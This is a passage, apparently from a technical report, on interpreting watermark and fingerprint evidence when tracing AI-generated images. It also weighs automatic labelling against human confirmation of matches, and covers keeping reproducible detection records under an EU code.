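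A fingerprint match is weaker evidence that a picture was copied from an AI image if the picture has no watermark. The picture may be a copy that lost its watermark, but it could also be an independent lookalike or the photograph from which the AI image was made. A similarity score does not indicate which picture came first. A watermark can help to distinguish these cases because the provider adds it to the AI output, so copies of the output can inherit it but the earlier photograph cannot. A missing watermark is equally consistent with a damaged copy and the earlier photograph. An original camera file or a publication date earlier than the AI image's timestamp would be much better evidence that the picture is not a copy.

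The watermark and fingerprint conflict if they lead to different records. The benchmark does not report how often this happens. A collage could cause it if the watermark comes from one picture and another picture dominates the fingerprint. So could a copied watermark, a false fingerprint match, or one picture registered by two providers. The investigator should open both records and compare the pictures, because a high fingerprint score cannot show that the watermark is wrong. If the watermark's record shows a completely different scene, the most likely explanation is that the watermark was copied.

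An investigator who finds neither signal learns very little, and cannot conclude that the picture is a real photograph. In the benchmark, neither signal was found in almost a third of altered copies, and the share would probably be much higher for regenerated pictures. The picture might also come from a provider whose tool the investigator did not try, from an open model that adds no watermark, or from a camera.

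### Acting on matches at scale

The main argument for acting automatically is volume. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that fingerprinting a million images with DINOv2-S costs about 66 cents in computing time. A person would need almost 17,000 hours to spend one minute on each. If platforms waited for human confirmation, most AI-generated pictures would spread without a label, and the marks that EU law requires would do little for the people who see those pictures.

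Delay also causes harm, which concern about false matches can obscure. A fake picture of an explosion or a political candidate may do most of its damage within hours. An automatic "possibly AI-generated" label that links to the candidate manifest warns viewers while leaving the picture online, and the platform can remove the label if it is wrong.

Kazempourradi and colleagues take the opposite position and advise that a person confirm every match. Their strongest reason is that ordinary error rates don't account for attackers, who choose the pictures most likely to fool the system. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph needs only one successful forgery. The false label can then do lasting damage, because viewers who have seen it may not return to see the correction.

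The case for labelling a picture automatically is persuasive when an exact key leads to a registered picture and the fingerprint also matches. It is much weaker when only the fingerprint matches, since such a match would be wrong about half the time in the example of a million pictures. Even when both signals match, a person should compare the pictures before a picture is removed, an account is penalised or a provider is accused. Those decisions are harder to reverse, and they are the ones an attacker would most want to trigger.

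Anyone who acts on a match should keep enough information for someone else to repeat the check. Under the EU code, users can download a signed detection result with a timestamp and a hash of the file they submitted. The investigator should also record the software version and hardware, because the same file can give different readings on different computers. In the benchmark, 2 of 13 watermarked files produced slightly different bits on two types of processor because of differences in colour conversion. The Marr–Hildreth image hash was less stable, and 23 of 200 pictures no longer matched their original fingerprints when the second computer recalculated them.
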